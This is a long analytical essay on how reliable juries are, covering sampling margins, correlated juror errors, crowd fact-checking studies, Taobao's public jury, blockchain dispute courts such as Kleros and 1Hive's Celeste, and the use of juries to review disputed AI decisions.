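Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. The margin is widest when the community is evenly split. In that case, the margin for 200 jurors at 99% confidence is 2.58 × √(0.25 / 200), or about nine percentage points. The community's size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the jury. Halving the margin takes four times as many jurors.

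ETHGlobal's *JuryDAO* (2025) describes a hackathon project that draws a jury for each of a DAO's proposals. Its developers say that Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a random sample is likely to stray from the average, guarantee that 200 jurors accurately represent the community with 99% confidence. That claim needs a margin of error, which is about nine points for 200 jurors at that confidence level, so a 55 to 45 split would leave open which side the community prefers. Some advocates of electing officials by jury say that about 40 people are enough, but 40 jurors have a margin of about 15 points even at the lower confidence level of 95%.

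The table shows how often a random jury would choose the side that most of the community prefers, if a coin toss settles ties.

| Split in the community | 40 jurors | 200 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 60% | 71% |
| 55 to 45 | 74% | 92% |
| 60 to 40 | 90% | over 99% |

A jury of 200 has a 99% chance of matching the community's majority only if the community splits at least about 58 to 42. Mistakes on closer questions may be tolerable, because almost as many people wanted the other result. These mistakes matter more when a vote of 52 to 48 would release the whole treasury.

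These figures also assume that everyone has the same chance of selection and agrees to serve. JuryDAO weights its draw by stake, counting no holder for more than 5%, so its juries represent tokens rather than people. Suppose 100 large holders own 60% of the tokens and support a proposal, while 900 small holders oppose it. If people can fill several seats, about 60% of the jury will support a proposal that 90% of the members oppose. JuryDAO reduces this effect by giving each account only one seat. But it also multiplies each holder's weight by a reputation score between 10 and 200, so one person can be 20 times as likely as another with the same stake to be picked for a given seat.

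### Getting the right answer

Condorcet's theorem concerns how likely a majority is to be right. If each juror independently has a chance *p* of being right, the earlier formula for an attacker's chance of winning a majority of seats gives the majority's chance of being right, with *p* in place of *q*.

| Jurors | Each juror right 70% of the time | Each juror right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
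| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 7 | 87% | 39% |
| 15 | 95% | 35% |
| 31 | 99% | 29% |

When each juror is right 70% of the time, going from three jurors to seven raises the chance of a correct verdict by nine percentage points. Going from 15 to 31 takes 16 more jurors and raises it by only four. A smaller jury can do better if its jurors are more accurate. Three jurors who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct verdict in 90% of cases, more often than seven jurors who are each right 70% of the time.

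When each juror is right 45% of the time, enlarging the jury makes its verdict less likely to be right, as in the Philadelphia example. Organisers can't tell from the votes alone which column applies to their jurors, so they need some cases with known answers.

### When jurors make the same mistakes

The first column of that table is too optimistic for most real juries, because jurors tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose jurors are still right 70% of the time on average. In 80% of cases the evidence is straightforward, and each juror has an 80% chance of being right. The other 20% contain something misleading, such as a forged certificate, and each juror's chance of being right falls to 30%.

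A panel of three is then right 76% of the time, a panel of seven 80%, and a panel of 31 still 80% rather than 99%. The extra jurors make the panel almost certain to be right about the straightforward cases, but also almost certain to be wrong about the forgeries.

In this example, the correlation between two jurors' errors is 0.19. By the formula Kohli used for AI judges, the 31 jurors are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones. Adding more jurors can't raise that number above 1 divided by the correlation, or about five. For Kohli's AI judges, the limit was about 2.6, and the first five of the nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's independence.

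A varied jury can reach higher accuracy because its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, used 21 combinations of AI models and prompts as judges. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge. Human juries probably benefit in the same way. Ten cardiologists who trained at one hospital may all miss something that a nurse or a pharmacist would notice.

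*Accord* lists several reasons why jurors' errors might coincide, including shared misinformation, professional bias and evidence shaped by a single operator. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that such dependence is normal, because courtroom jurors all see the same body of evidence. Even if their votes are independent given that evidence, they are not independent given only the truth. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, a large jury that follows it will be wrong about as often, and only new evidence can lower that error rate.

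Correlated errors also make a panel look more certain than it should. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. With 14 independent advisers, at least two would take each side in 95% of cases. With strongly correlated advisers, that fell to 63%, even though each adviser was no more accurate. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence when the jurors have similar backgrounds or sources.

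### How ordinary people compare with fact-checkers

Studies of misinformation have compared panels of ordinary people with professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

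All three professional fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of articles, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. When 22 laypeople, balanced by party, rated the articles knowing who had published them, their average rating had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Crowds of 26 separated true articles from the rest much better when the fact-checkers were unanimous.

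*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a more cautious conclusion. About 90 Americans and several fact-checkers judged each of 135 popular articles from low-quality sources within three days of publication. Under simple voting rules, crowds of randomly chosen or politically balanced respondents matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single fact-checker (the same researchers' *A Modest Ox*, Tech Policy Press, 2021). Machine learning raised the best crowds' agreement to 68%, close to the professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

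Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, explain part of the difference. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with just one other. An average is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. When the crowd was also compared with a single fact-checker, it did slightly worse than a professional. The gap that Godel and colleagues found could also be partly due to chance, since a score based on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight points.

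Resnick and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on 368 articles drawn from both studies. For each article and each set of instructions, they collected 54 ratings, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists rated the same articles. The researchers measured how well panels of different sizes predicted the ratings of a journalist who wasn't on the panel. The table shows how many lay raters it took to match one, two or three journalists.

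| What the lay raters did | One journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the article | 7.7 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Also searched for evidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Also reviewed links that others had found | 3.8 | 13.6 | more than 54 |

The raters' task mattered more than their number. Four people who each earned $1 for searching for evidence could replace one journalist, while 54 people who only opened the article couldn't replace two.

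The search requirement may not explain all of the improvement. Only 28% of the workers assigned to search passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those who only had to open the article, so the searchers may have been more diligent from the start. They also rated articles weeks or months after publication, when corrections were easier to find. That delay would suit a jury hearing an appeal, but not one trying to stop a rumour on its first day. On the 109 political articles, even 54 raters did worse than three journalists.

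The journalists' ratings are an imperfect ground truth. Among raters who searched for evidence, about two liberals or five to six conservatives could match one journalist. Liberal raters may have been better at the task, or they may have shared a bias with the journalists. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations because nobody had a list of correct answers.

A later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023), supports the optimistic view in its title. It shares three authors with the 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check on that study's conclusions.

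### Should jurors talk before they vote?

Discussion lets jurors pool what they know. In the chest pain case, one juror might notice that the patient mentioned a numb left arm halfway through the conversation, and tell the others. But a confident juror who is mistaken can also persuade everyone, and the five votes then reflect only one opinion. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between making voters more competent and keeping them independent.

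The size of the panel affects whether jurors' individual accuracy or their independence matters more. Suppose discussion raises each juror's chance of being right from 70% to 85%, but leaves them all with the same opinion. A panel of three improves from 78% to 85%, but a panel of 15 falls from 95% to 85% because it loses the benefit of combining separate judgements.

The experiment by Resnick and colleagues offers some evidence, although its raters shared links and didn't talk. Reviewing the same links brought liberals and conservatives closer together than searching alone did. Individual raters did about equally well either way, but panels whose members had searched separately predicted the journalists' judgments better. The researchers suggest a common set of links led raters into the same errors. They expect the best procedure to combine separate searches with a look at what others found,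 especially people with different politics.

Jurors could read the case and cast a sealed vote, then discuss it and vote again. Organisers who keep both votes can see, at least on cases with known answers, whether discussion brought out new facts or merely made people conform.

On questions of value, discussion also changes what the jury represents. Patients who have spent a day hearing from ambulance crews no longer hold the opinions of patients in general. Their verdict estimates what other patients would think if they had heard the same things. That may be what the health service wants to know, but the service should state that this is what it measured.

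### Buyers and sellers on Taobao

The largest body of evidence on user juries comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. It set up its Public Jury in 2012, and by the end of 2018 about 1.7 million users had voted on 16 million cases. In a typical dispute, a buyer says the goods don't match their description and the seller refuses a refund. Jurors are volunteers who have held an account in good standing for a year and passed an exam. Taobao sends them cases at random and gives them experience points for each vote, whether or not they agree with the majority.

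*Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) analysed 618,329 disputes from June 2016 to February 2018, in which 155,520 jurors cast more than 6.2 million votes. About 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that this put them at a disadvantage. Among jurors voting on the same case, those who were sellers were about four percentage points more likely than buyers to side with the seller. Since about 40% of all votes favoured sellers, this is a relative increase of roughly 10%.

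The gap was about 23 points among jurors with no experience and only 1.3 points at the median experience level. But that median is calculated across votes, and the most active 10% of jurors cast over 90% of them. The median vote came from someone who had judged more than 10,000 cases, while the median juror had judged three in the period studied. On the fitted line, a juror with the median juror's experience would still have a gap of about 14 points. A jury of people who serve once, as in most proposals for sortition, would be more like Taobao's newcomers than its veterans.

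Jurors also became more partisan after Taobao showed them that their side had lost more often than they thought it should. Feedback meant to help jurors improve may therefore make them more biased.

This bias rarely changed the verdict. During most of the period, the first side to get seven votes won. Kwan and colleagues estimated by simulation that bias between buyers and sellers changed at most 2% of outcomes under that rule. Requiring 16 votes instead would have reduced the number of affected cases by only 4% to 17%, because larger panels drew in less experienced jurors, and might have doubled the time to a verdict. Sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to newcomers would have cut the number by at least 40% and given the newcomers practice.

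The 2% figure is not an error rate, because the researchers had no correct verdicts to compare with and so couldn't detect mistakes that buyers and sellers both made. Appeals don't reveal such mistakes either. A dissatisfied party can ask Taobao's staff to re-examine a case, according to Sixth Tone, but fewer than 100 of the more than 600,000 cases in the data were marked as appealed. People may have accepted the verdicts, or they may have thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) credits Taobao with resolving disputes efficiently but identifies transparency as an important challenge.

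### Scoring an AI system when jurors disagree

If jurors disagree as often as Deep Funding's did, a single verdict per case hides how divided they were. Organisers can start by publishing how the jurors split on each case. For an AI system, approving an answer that three of five jurors rejected is a less serious error than approving one that all five rejected.

On subjective questions, an AI system's score can depend on whether it is compared with individual jurors or with their majority vote. Suppose 60% of patients find a chatbot's reply too blunt, and an AI reviewer labels it "too blunt". The reviewer agrees with 60% of patients, but scored against the majority vote of a very large jury, it would be right nearly 100% of the time. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring an AI system against one juror at a time and averaging the results.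 The paper proves that on subjective questions this gives an unbiased estimate of how well the system matches people's judgements, while scoring against majority votes can rank the worse of two systems first.

Organisers with a limited number of judgements can estimate how often a system agrees with jurors more precisely by using more cases and fewer jurors per case. If the system agrees with jurors about 80% of the time, one juror on each of 300 cases gives a margin of error of about five points. Three jurors on each of 100 cases could give a margin of up to eight points, because jurors who look at the same case partly repeat one another. Organisers still need two or more jurors on some cases to measure how often jurors disagree with one another.

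Questions of fact are harder to score from votes. Suppose the jurors' verdicts are right in 90% of cases. A system that is always right will agree with them 90% of the time, but so will a system that repeats all their mistakes and makes an equal number of its own, although it is right in only 80% of cases. Resnick, Kong and colleagues proved that no fixed panel size removes this problem in general, and that a larger panel can rank two systems in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly. They advise organisers to obtain the real answers for at least a sample of cases, for example by waiting for a patient's biopsy results.

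To make an AI system's score easier to interpret, organisers can work out how many human raters it takes to match the system. This number is called rater equivalence, formerly survey equivalence. Several people judge each case, and the organisers set one person's answer aside. They measure how well the AI system predicts that answer, then how well panels of one, two, three or more of the other people predict it. The system's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that predicts the answer at least as well as the system does.

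The researchers applied the method to three existing systems:

- A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters after they had corrected its probabilities, and 4.24 before.
- A program that predicts whether people will find a news event credible was worth 0.48 raters, so asking one person about every second event would have been as informative.
- Reddit's votes were worth 2.39 raters at predicting which of two images people would prefer, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

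The result depends on how the organisers combine the human answers. The researchers' preferred rule learns from the other cases how often the next person agrees after a given set of answers. When they instead treated the share of raters who chose an image as the probability that the next person would choose it, Reddit's votes appeared to be worth 11.41 raters rather than 2.39. After a single vote, this cruder rule predicts with certainty that the next person will agree, and it scores badly when they don't. That makes the human panel look weak, and the AI system looks better than it is by comparison.

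A high rater equivalence means that a system predicts the jurors well, including any mistakes they share. It can differ between groups, so a chatbot reviewer equivalent to five raters for young patients might be equivalent to less than one rater for older patients. It can also fall after testing if applicants start tailoring their applications to the system that scores them, so the organisers will need new jury verdicts on the new applications.

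## What have juries decided in blockchain governance?

Blockchain juries have mostly decided whether something meets written criteria, such as whether an entry belongs on a list. They have heard far fewer disputes about whether a proposal breaks an organisation's own rules, and have rarely judged whether a proposal is a good idea.

### Lists and claims

Kleros has by far the longest record. By November 2020, about 400 jurors had resolved almost 500 disputes and earned about $123,000 in fees. The total had passed 1,500 by March 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023). Kleros counted more than 2,000 when it introduced the test version of its new court in late 2024, which works out to about 30 disputes a month since November 2020. By comparison, Taobao's volunteers voted on 16 million cases in about six years.

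The main sources of disputes are lists that anyone can add to, payments held in escrow, and insurance claims. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman also mention smaller uses, including social networks and Gitcoin grants. In a typical list dispute, someone pays a deposit to add a token, someone else objects that the entry is wrong, and jurors compare the entry with the list's written policy. In an insurance dispute, jurors similarly decide whether the policy's wording covers a loss.

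These questions are narrow, but *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) points out that keeping something off a list can cost its owner money and damage their reputation. It also notes that many people reach Kleros through another platform that uses it in the background, as Lemon's customers do. The caseload therefore depends heavily on which companies and projects adopt the court.

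The totals don't show how often losers appealed or how often a larger panel reversed the first ruling. Kleros records votes and appeals on public blockchains, so researchers could count both. But a reversal shows only that two panels disagreed, and the larger one may have been wrong. A low reversal rate would also be hard to interpret, because people with small claims often can't justify the cost of an appeal.

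Many rulings may also have needed little reading, since "Reject" wins most disputes over Kleros's register of humans.

### How members challenge a proposal

A smart contract can enforce a $10,000 limit on grants, but not a requirement that grants support "a healthy community economy". Aragon, which makes software for DAOs, designed its court partly for requirements of the second kind. An organisation could write an agreement containing what Aragon called "subjective constraints", and jurors would decide whether a proposal broke it.

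1Hive, a DAO with a token called Honey, used a similar system. It calls its agreement a covenant and its court Celeste. A challenge goes through four steps:

1. The proposer puts down a deposit and declares that the proposal follows the covenant.
2. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal, which puts it on hold.
3. The proposer can settle and give up the deposit, or pay the jurors' fees and take the case to Celeste, as *Raise to Celeste* explains.
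4. Randomly drawn jurors, called keepers, decide whether the proposal is compatible with the covenant. If it is, the software lets it continue. If not, the software blocks it.

This lets 1Hive accept proposals from anyone without appointing people to screen them. A member with few tokens can also stop a proposal that breaks the rules, even if the largest holders support it. Jurors hear a case only when someone objects and the proposer refuses to back down.

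Celeste is an adapted copy of Aragon Court. 1Hive added BrightID, a proof-of-personhood system, to limit how much stake each person could use. Aragon Court's jurors could allow an action, block it or refuse to rule. Aragon's *Dispute lifecycle* told them to vote the way they thought most other jurors would. Each appeal tripled the size of the panel, and after the final appeal every active juror could vote. If nobody put up money to oppose an appeal, the appellant won without another vote.

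### Checking that a vote really passed

Jurors can also check whether someone is carrying out the decision members made. Many DAOs vote off-chain, meaning outside the blockchain, because it is free. But the program holding the DAO's money has no access to the result, so someone has to submit the payments, and that person could submit payments that members didn't approve.

From 2021, Aragon offered three governance products. Members voted for free in Voice, and Govern carried out the result on the blockchain. If a transaction in Govern contradicted the vote in Voice, a member could dispute it in Aragon Court, where jurors would allow or block the transaction.

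Kleros has a tool called Governor for the same purpose. Kleros jurors used it in 2023 to stop the attempted theft from Proof of Humanity's treasury. Kleros was still developing a second version in November 2025.

The transactions submitted after a vote can also be wrong by accident. In May 2026, Kleros reported that its own members had approved a new court with hidden votes, but an error in the transaction prevented the change, so someone had to draft a new proposal. A jury could have confirmed that the first vote passed, but someone would still have had to write a working transaction.

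### Few disputes, and a court that closed

Aragon Court had resolved fewer than 50 disputes by March 2023, although people had created thousands of DAOs with Aragon's software. When Aragon's governing association announced in late 2023 that it would dissolve, Aragon wrote that it had "tried, and failed, to launch a court system". A small number of disputes could otherwise be a good sign, because the threat of a challenge may deter bad proposals.

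Aragon closed its court's website on December 1, 2024. Its *Legacy Product Update* describes the court, Govern and Voice as "too prescriptive and complex for broad adoption". Aragon's newer software lets a DAO choose a group, such as its token holders, that can veto a proposal before it takes effect. This is simpler than drawing a jury, but it may return the decision to the large token holders whose power a jury could have checked.

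The blockchain court Jur planned three kinds of arbitration for disputes of different severity, but had not resolved any by March 2023. In October 2023, *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review by researchers that included members of Kleros, described both Jur and Aragon's project as no longer actively maintained. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman list four more projects that failed or never launched: Sagewise, Oath, Juris and Aspera.

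### Five rulings on one grant

The best-documented challenge to a proposal is 1Hive's *Dispute #7*. In 2022 a member called paul2 asked for 1,575 Honey tokens to reward people for past work for the community. 1Hive used conviction voting, in which a vote gains weight the longer a member leaves it on a proposal. The request was far above 1Hive's spending limit, so paul2 split it into five parts of 315 tokens each.

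The first part passed without a challenge. On July 22, a member challenged the next part, arguing that a programme of this size would harm the "healthy community economy" that the covenant was meant to protect. The proposer replied that 1Hive needed the money to encourage people to contribute. The covenant didn't forbid splitting a request, and nobody had objected to it before.

Luke, one of 1Hive's founding members, then submitted a different argument, that splitting the request got around conviction voting, which was supposed to make large grants hard to pass.

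Only one keeper voted in the first round, and that vote blocked the proposal. After an appeal, a second panel allowed it, and so did the next two. The fourth appeal sent the case to all the keepers. On August 30, after 39 days, 71% of the votes were to block it.

1Hive's account suggests two reasons for the reversal. The keepers who had voted to allow the grant followed 1Hive more closely than those who hadn't voted, and may have wanted payments from the programme themselves. The final vote also came after a much longer discussion, mainly about Luke's argument, on the chat service Discord. The votes don't show whether the discussion helped keepers understand the rule's purpose or whether they deferred to a founder.

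If Celeste kept Aragon Court's payment rules, only the final ruling counted, so keepers who voted with the majority in the middle three rounds lost part of their stake and the lone voter in the first round gained. A keeper could reasonably learn from this to watch what influential members say on Discord.

The ruling led 1Hive's members to accept that people shouldn't split a request to get around conviction voting, and to discuss raising the spending limit. They also considered adding specific prohibitions to the covenant, but preferred to state the community's values and let keepers interpret them case by case. This makes the covenant harder to evade through loopholes, but it gives jurors less text to agree on and leaves proposers less certain about what is allowed.

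The case was the first to reach all the keepers, and it concerned the 110th proposal in 1Hive's system. If 1Hive and Celeste numbered everything in order, keepers had heard at most eight disputes by then, or about one for every 14 proposals, not counting any challenges that proposers settled.

Another DAO, the Token Engineering Commons, planned a vote on whether to use Celeste for its proposals, according to its page *Celeste*. 1Hive now assigns rulings on the newer version of its governance software to a "Tribunal Safe", a wallet that several chosen people control together, rather than to a jury drawn afresh for each dispute.

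### Four jurors on the future of Cosmos

In November 2022, the Validator Commons asked a jury a much broader question, whether Proposal 82 was good for the Cosmos Hub blockchain. Validators run the computers that keep such a blockchain going and vote on proposals on behalf of people who have delegated tokens to them. The proposal, known as ATOM 2.0, set out a new long-term vision for the Hub and its token, ATOM.

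Validator Commons (2022) published the result. Eleven people had joined the jury pool through an open form. The organisers drew three of them at random and invited a fourth juror in advance to ensure enough people attended. All four represented validators or held tokens. They met online for two hours on November 10, with a professional moderator and one expert witness, Sam Hart of the Interchain Foundation.

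The jurors unanimously recommended a "yes" vote. They liked the long-term vision and thought the proposal would bring value to ATOM holders. They also warned that it had divided the community and said it should be the start of a deeper discussion, not a final plan. The recommendation was not binding, even on the jurors, and the proposal later failed in the vote.

That doesn't prove the jury wrong, because the jurors were answering a question of value and the full vote counted tokens instead of people. The Hub also rejects a proposal if more than a third of the votes are "no with veto", so a proposal can fail without most voters opposing it. But the pilot provides almost no evidence that the jury represented validators in general. If exactly half of all validators had supported the proposal, four drawn at random would all have supported it one time in 16, even without a discussion that might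 lead them to agree.

The choice of witness was another weakness. Hart called the conversation thoughtful and constructive, but a reader of the recruitment post pointed out that jurors had heard only from the proposal's side. The reader suggested adding an expert who opposed it, as in a trial.

The organisers wanted to hold juries every two weeks. Under the rules in Validator Commons' *Validator Jury*, jurors would get at least five days' notice and publish their recommendation at least three days before voting closed. The organisers would publish the names of everyone in the pool and hold hearings in public, but jurors would deliberate in private. If the jurors weren't unanimous, they would have to explain their discussion in writing.

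In *Yes, jury duty is cool AND saves you time*, Josh, one of the organisers, offered validators $50 per session. The main selling point was that they would study only the proposals they were drawn for. The fee didn't depend on how they voted, so jurors had no financial reason to copy each other.

A second jury was due to consider Proposal 95 in February 2023. In *Validator Commons*, Josh (2023) also sought 3,000 ATOM that month to pay for at least two more juries and staff to organise and study them. Some readers supported the request, but others worried that it would help validators coordinate at the expense of the people who delegate tokens to them. Josh replied that validators already coordinate and that an institution like the Validator Commons would bring this into the open.

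The organisers paused the request in April and applied to another funding programme instead. Validator Commons' results page, *Juries*, lists only the jury on Proposal 82.

### What would count as evidence of accuracy?

Kleros has decided enough cases for researchers to estimate how often its jurors are wrong. In 2020, however, Schwartzbach noted that nobody had studied this error rate, so it was only a conjecture that the jurors converge on the truth. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach showed that jurors can also agree on wrong answers, so agreement between them can't settle the question.

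Kleros's bribery pilot doesn't show how accurate its jurors are either, because a juror who resists a bribe may still misread an insurance policy. Even on resistance to attacks, *Decentralized justice* calls for more research over longer periods and with different kinds of jurors.

Kyriakides and colleagues at the University of Nicosia, who are outside observers, describe a juror pool of people who chose to join, have money to stake and are comfortable with cryptocurrency. Some treat jury service as a way to earn a return on their tokens. The researchers also credit Kleros with resolving simple disputes quickly and cheaply, but don't estimate how often the rulings are right.

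Researchers could have independent experts judge a random sample of past cases, including ones nobody appealed, without seeing the rulings. If the experts disagreed with the jurors in 20 of 200 cases, the disagreement rate would be 10%, give or take four percentage points. Some disagreements would be matters of interpretation, so more than one expert would need to judge some of the cases to show how often experts disagree with each other. Aragon Court and Celeste heard too few disputes for a precise estimate, but reading each one closely could still show how jurors used the rules.

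### Why juries seldom judge merit

Written rules suit courts that pay jurors to agree, because they give every juror the same starting point. Kyriakides and colleagues argue that following the majority works better for disputes about facts or rules than for disputes about competing values. Jurors deciding whether a DAO should spend its money on software or advertising may do best by guessing which is more popular among token holders.

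Rule questions also require fewer juries than questions of merit. If members challenge one proposal in 14, a DAO with 140 proposals a year needs ten juries to decide the challenges, but 140 to judge every proposal on its merits. Kleros and Deep Funding have already found it hard to attract a broad pool of jurors.

The Cosmos jurors supported the proposal as a statement of direction but wanted more discussion before anyone acted on it. This is useful advice for voters, but software can't execute it, though it can easily carry out a ruling to allow or block a proposal.

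Token holders' power probably matters too. If they let a jury enforce their covenant, they give up only the ability to break their own rules, but if they let it judge proposals on merit, they give up the decision itself. In most DAOs, they would have to vote for that change.

However, *Dispute #7* shows that it is hard to separate whether a proposal follows the rules from whether it has merit. Jurors who decide whether a grant supports a "healthy community economy", a phrase from a covenant, are largely judging the grant's merit. A DAO that writes its rules in terms of values is therefore asking jurors to judge merit, though it may not have chosen or paid them to do that.

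The best argument for going further with juries is that somebody would study each proposal. If four jurors each spend two hours on a proposal, that takes eight hours in total, while 100 voters doing the same would take 200, and most voters won't do it. A jury can also question a witness and recommend changes, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't allow.

For now, a jury that judges a proposal's merit should advise voters instead of replacing them. Jurors should receive a flat fee and hear from both supporters and opponents, and organisers should publish how the panel split. A panel of 40 would be much more representative than a panel of four, but at $50 per juror it would cost $2,000 per proposal, so a DAO might reserve it for its largest decisions.

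Gangemi and Manzano Kharman propose something similar for disputes. Judges vote on who is right and can suggest settlements, and the users involved then vote on the suggestions. The more support a user received from the judges, the more their vote counts. The users still make the final decision, but they choose between options that the judges have had time to think through.

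## How would a disputed AI output reach a jury, and what have trials shown?

The juries at Kleros and 1Hive rule on things that people submit, such as list entries and grant proposals. An AI system can make thousands of decisions an hour without anyone submitting them to a court. An organisation that wants a jury to check those decisions has to choose which ones the jurors see, what question they answer and what happens after the verdict.

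Here are two hypothetical AI outputs that people might dispute. A local history group posts a 1936 photograph showing a swastika flag on the front of its town hall, and a social network's AI system removes it as extremist propaganda. A self-employed gardener applies for an $8,000 loan to buy a van, and a lender's AI system refuses because the gardener earned almost nothing in January and February.

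### Choosing the cases

The history group and the gardener can both complain. Random checks can also catch mistakes that nobody complains about, such as real propaganda that the system left up and loans it shouldn't have approved.

The organisation could also send jurors the cases in which its system has low confidence. Suppose the network's system removes 100,000 posts, 90,000 with high confidence and 10,000 with low confidence, and that 3% of the high-confidence removals and 40% of the low-confidence ones are wrong. Jurors who hear only the low-confidence cases will find plenty of mistakes, but they will never see 2,700 of the 6,700 wrong removals, because the system made those with high confidence.

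The organisation could instead rank cases by expected harm, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. A 5% chance of an error that costs someone $20,000 is an expected loss of $1,000, and a 40% chance of one that costs $500 is $200, so jurors would hear the first case sooner. This is easier for loans than for the photo, because someone has to put a price on losing the photo. The organisation could reserve a fifth of its jurors' time for random cases, to estimate the overall error rate, and use the rest for complaints and serious harms.

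### What the jurors see and decide

To judge the photo, jurors need to see it along with its caption, the network's rule, the system's reason and the group's objection. They don't need to know how many people reported the photo, and knowing might sway them.

The loan file is harder to prepare. The gardener's bank statements may reveal medical bills or donations to a church, and jurors may be able to guess ethnicity from an address. Someone has to remove those details without hiding the mistake. Jurors also need the figures the system used, because a language model's later explanation may not give the real reason for the refusal. The gardener should be able to check the file and add to it, since the lender prepared it.

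The question should also be worded so that jurors apply the rule, as in "Does this photo praise an extremist group?" If they are asked "Should this photo be on the site?", they may say whether they like it instead. A single case is the wrong place to change a rule that jurors think is bad. A working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes citizens' assemblies for questions of platform policy.

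In the loan case, the jurors could decide whether the lender applied its own policy on seasonal income to the right figures. "Will the gardener repay?" is a poor question because the gardener never got the money, so nobody can check the answer.

If the jury sides with the history group, the network restores the photo. If it sides with the gardener, the lender corrects the income figure and reassesses the application. Each organisation should then look for similar mistakes affecting other archive photos or seasonal workers, so that one verdict could lead to hundreds of corrections without a hearing for each.

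Developers can also train the system on the verdicts, but contested cases are not typical. Suppose jurors overturn 40% of the removals that people contest, but only 2% of all removals are wrong. A system trained only on contested cases could learn to leave up far too much content, so developers also need to include randomly chosen cases.

The closest real example to the gardener's case may be a peer-to-peer medical insurance platform where juries of users decide contested claims. In a preliminary analysis, *Unravelling Online Public Jury and Fairness on Digital Platforms*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues found that letting jurors interact and see the case information both helped and complicated fair judgement.

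### When the verdict comes days later

In the example from *Accord*, a ruling takes about four days. A system that checks 100 posts a second would make nearly 35 million more decisions in that time. A verdict can influence later decisions through training or new rules, but it can affect the disputed decision only if the organisation either delays the action until the jury has ruled or acts immediately and corrects any mistake afterwards.

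Delaying the loan until the jury rules is reasonable if the gardener can wait a week for the van. It also protects the lender, which can't easily recover money it has already paid out. The photo is a harder case. If the network hides it for four days, the group may miss the anniversary it wanted to mark, but if disputed posts stay up, one that does incite violence could get someone hurt before the jury decides.

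Later redress works best when the organisation can undo the damage. The network can restore the photo in a second, although most of its audience may no longer be interested. If an AI agent wrongly deletes a company's only copy of its accounts, a jury can award compensation but can't recover the accounts. For actions that are both urgent and irreversible, the organisation needs to set limits beforehand on what the system may do.

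### Digital juries and public acceptance

Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang tested "digital juries" for content moderation in 2020, with 82 participants in groups of six. In one version, jurors voted without seeing each other's votes. In another, they talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. Participants also saw decisions that the platform had made without them.

Participants rated the juries better than the usual process on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on effectiveness. More than half (55%) liked the platform's own process least. Those who preferred it mentioned its speed and had more faith in paid moderators and algorithms. Participants also disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it.

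These people had served on the juries themselves. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* surveyed 93 US Facebook users who hadn't. They saw decisions about highly disputed posts, which were attributed at random to a contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Their answers to five questions gave each process a score from 5 to 25. Expert panels scored about 1.7 points higher than juries, and juries did not clearly beat algorithms. About half the participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, while 18% chose the jury.

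Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each extra point of agreement on the researchers' scale raised the score by about 1.9. If a jury upheld the removal of the town hall photo, the history group would probably still consider the process unfair.

A larger survey tested whether a better jury would help. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that they disagreed with a panel's decision, and to rate the panel's legitimacy from 1 to 7:

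| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| 30 people from a nationally representative pool, who passed a knowledge test and discussed the case | 4.21 |

Enlarging a jury from 30 to 3,000 people brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the reverse. A platform could therefore make lay juries about as acceptable as expert panels, but it would need 30 people per case instead of three. The survey described imaginary panels, so it can't show how people would react if a real one ruled against them.

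Fairness also requires juries to treat similar cases alike. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested this by changing the names jurors saw for one another, so that they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because of group polarisation, in which discussion strengthens the view that most members already held. A jury can therefore make the same mistake consistently.

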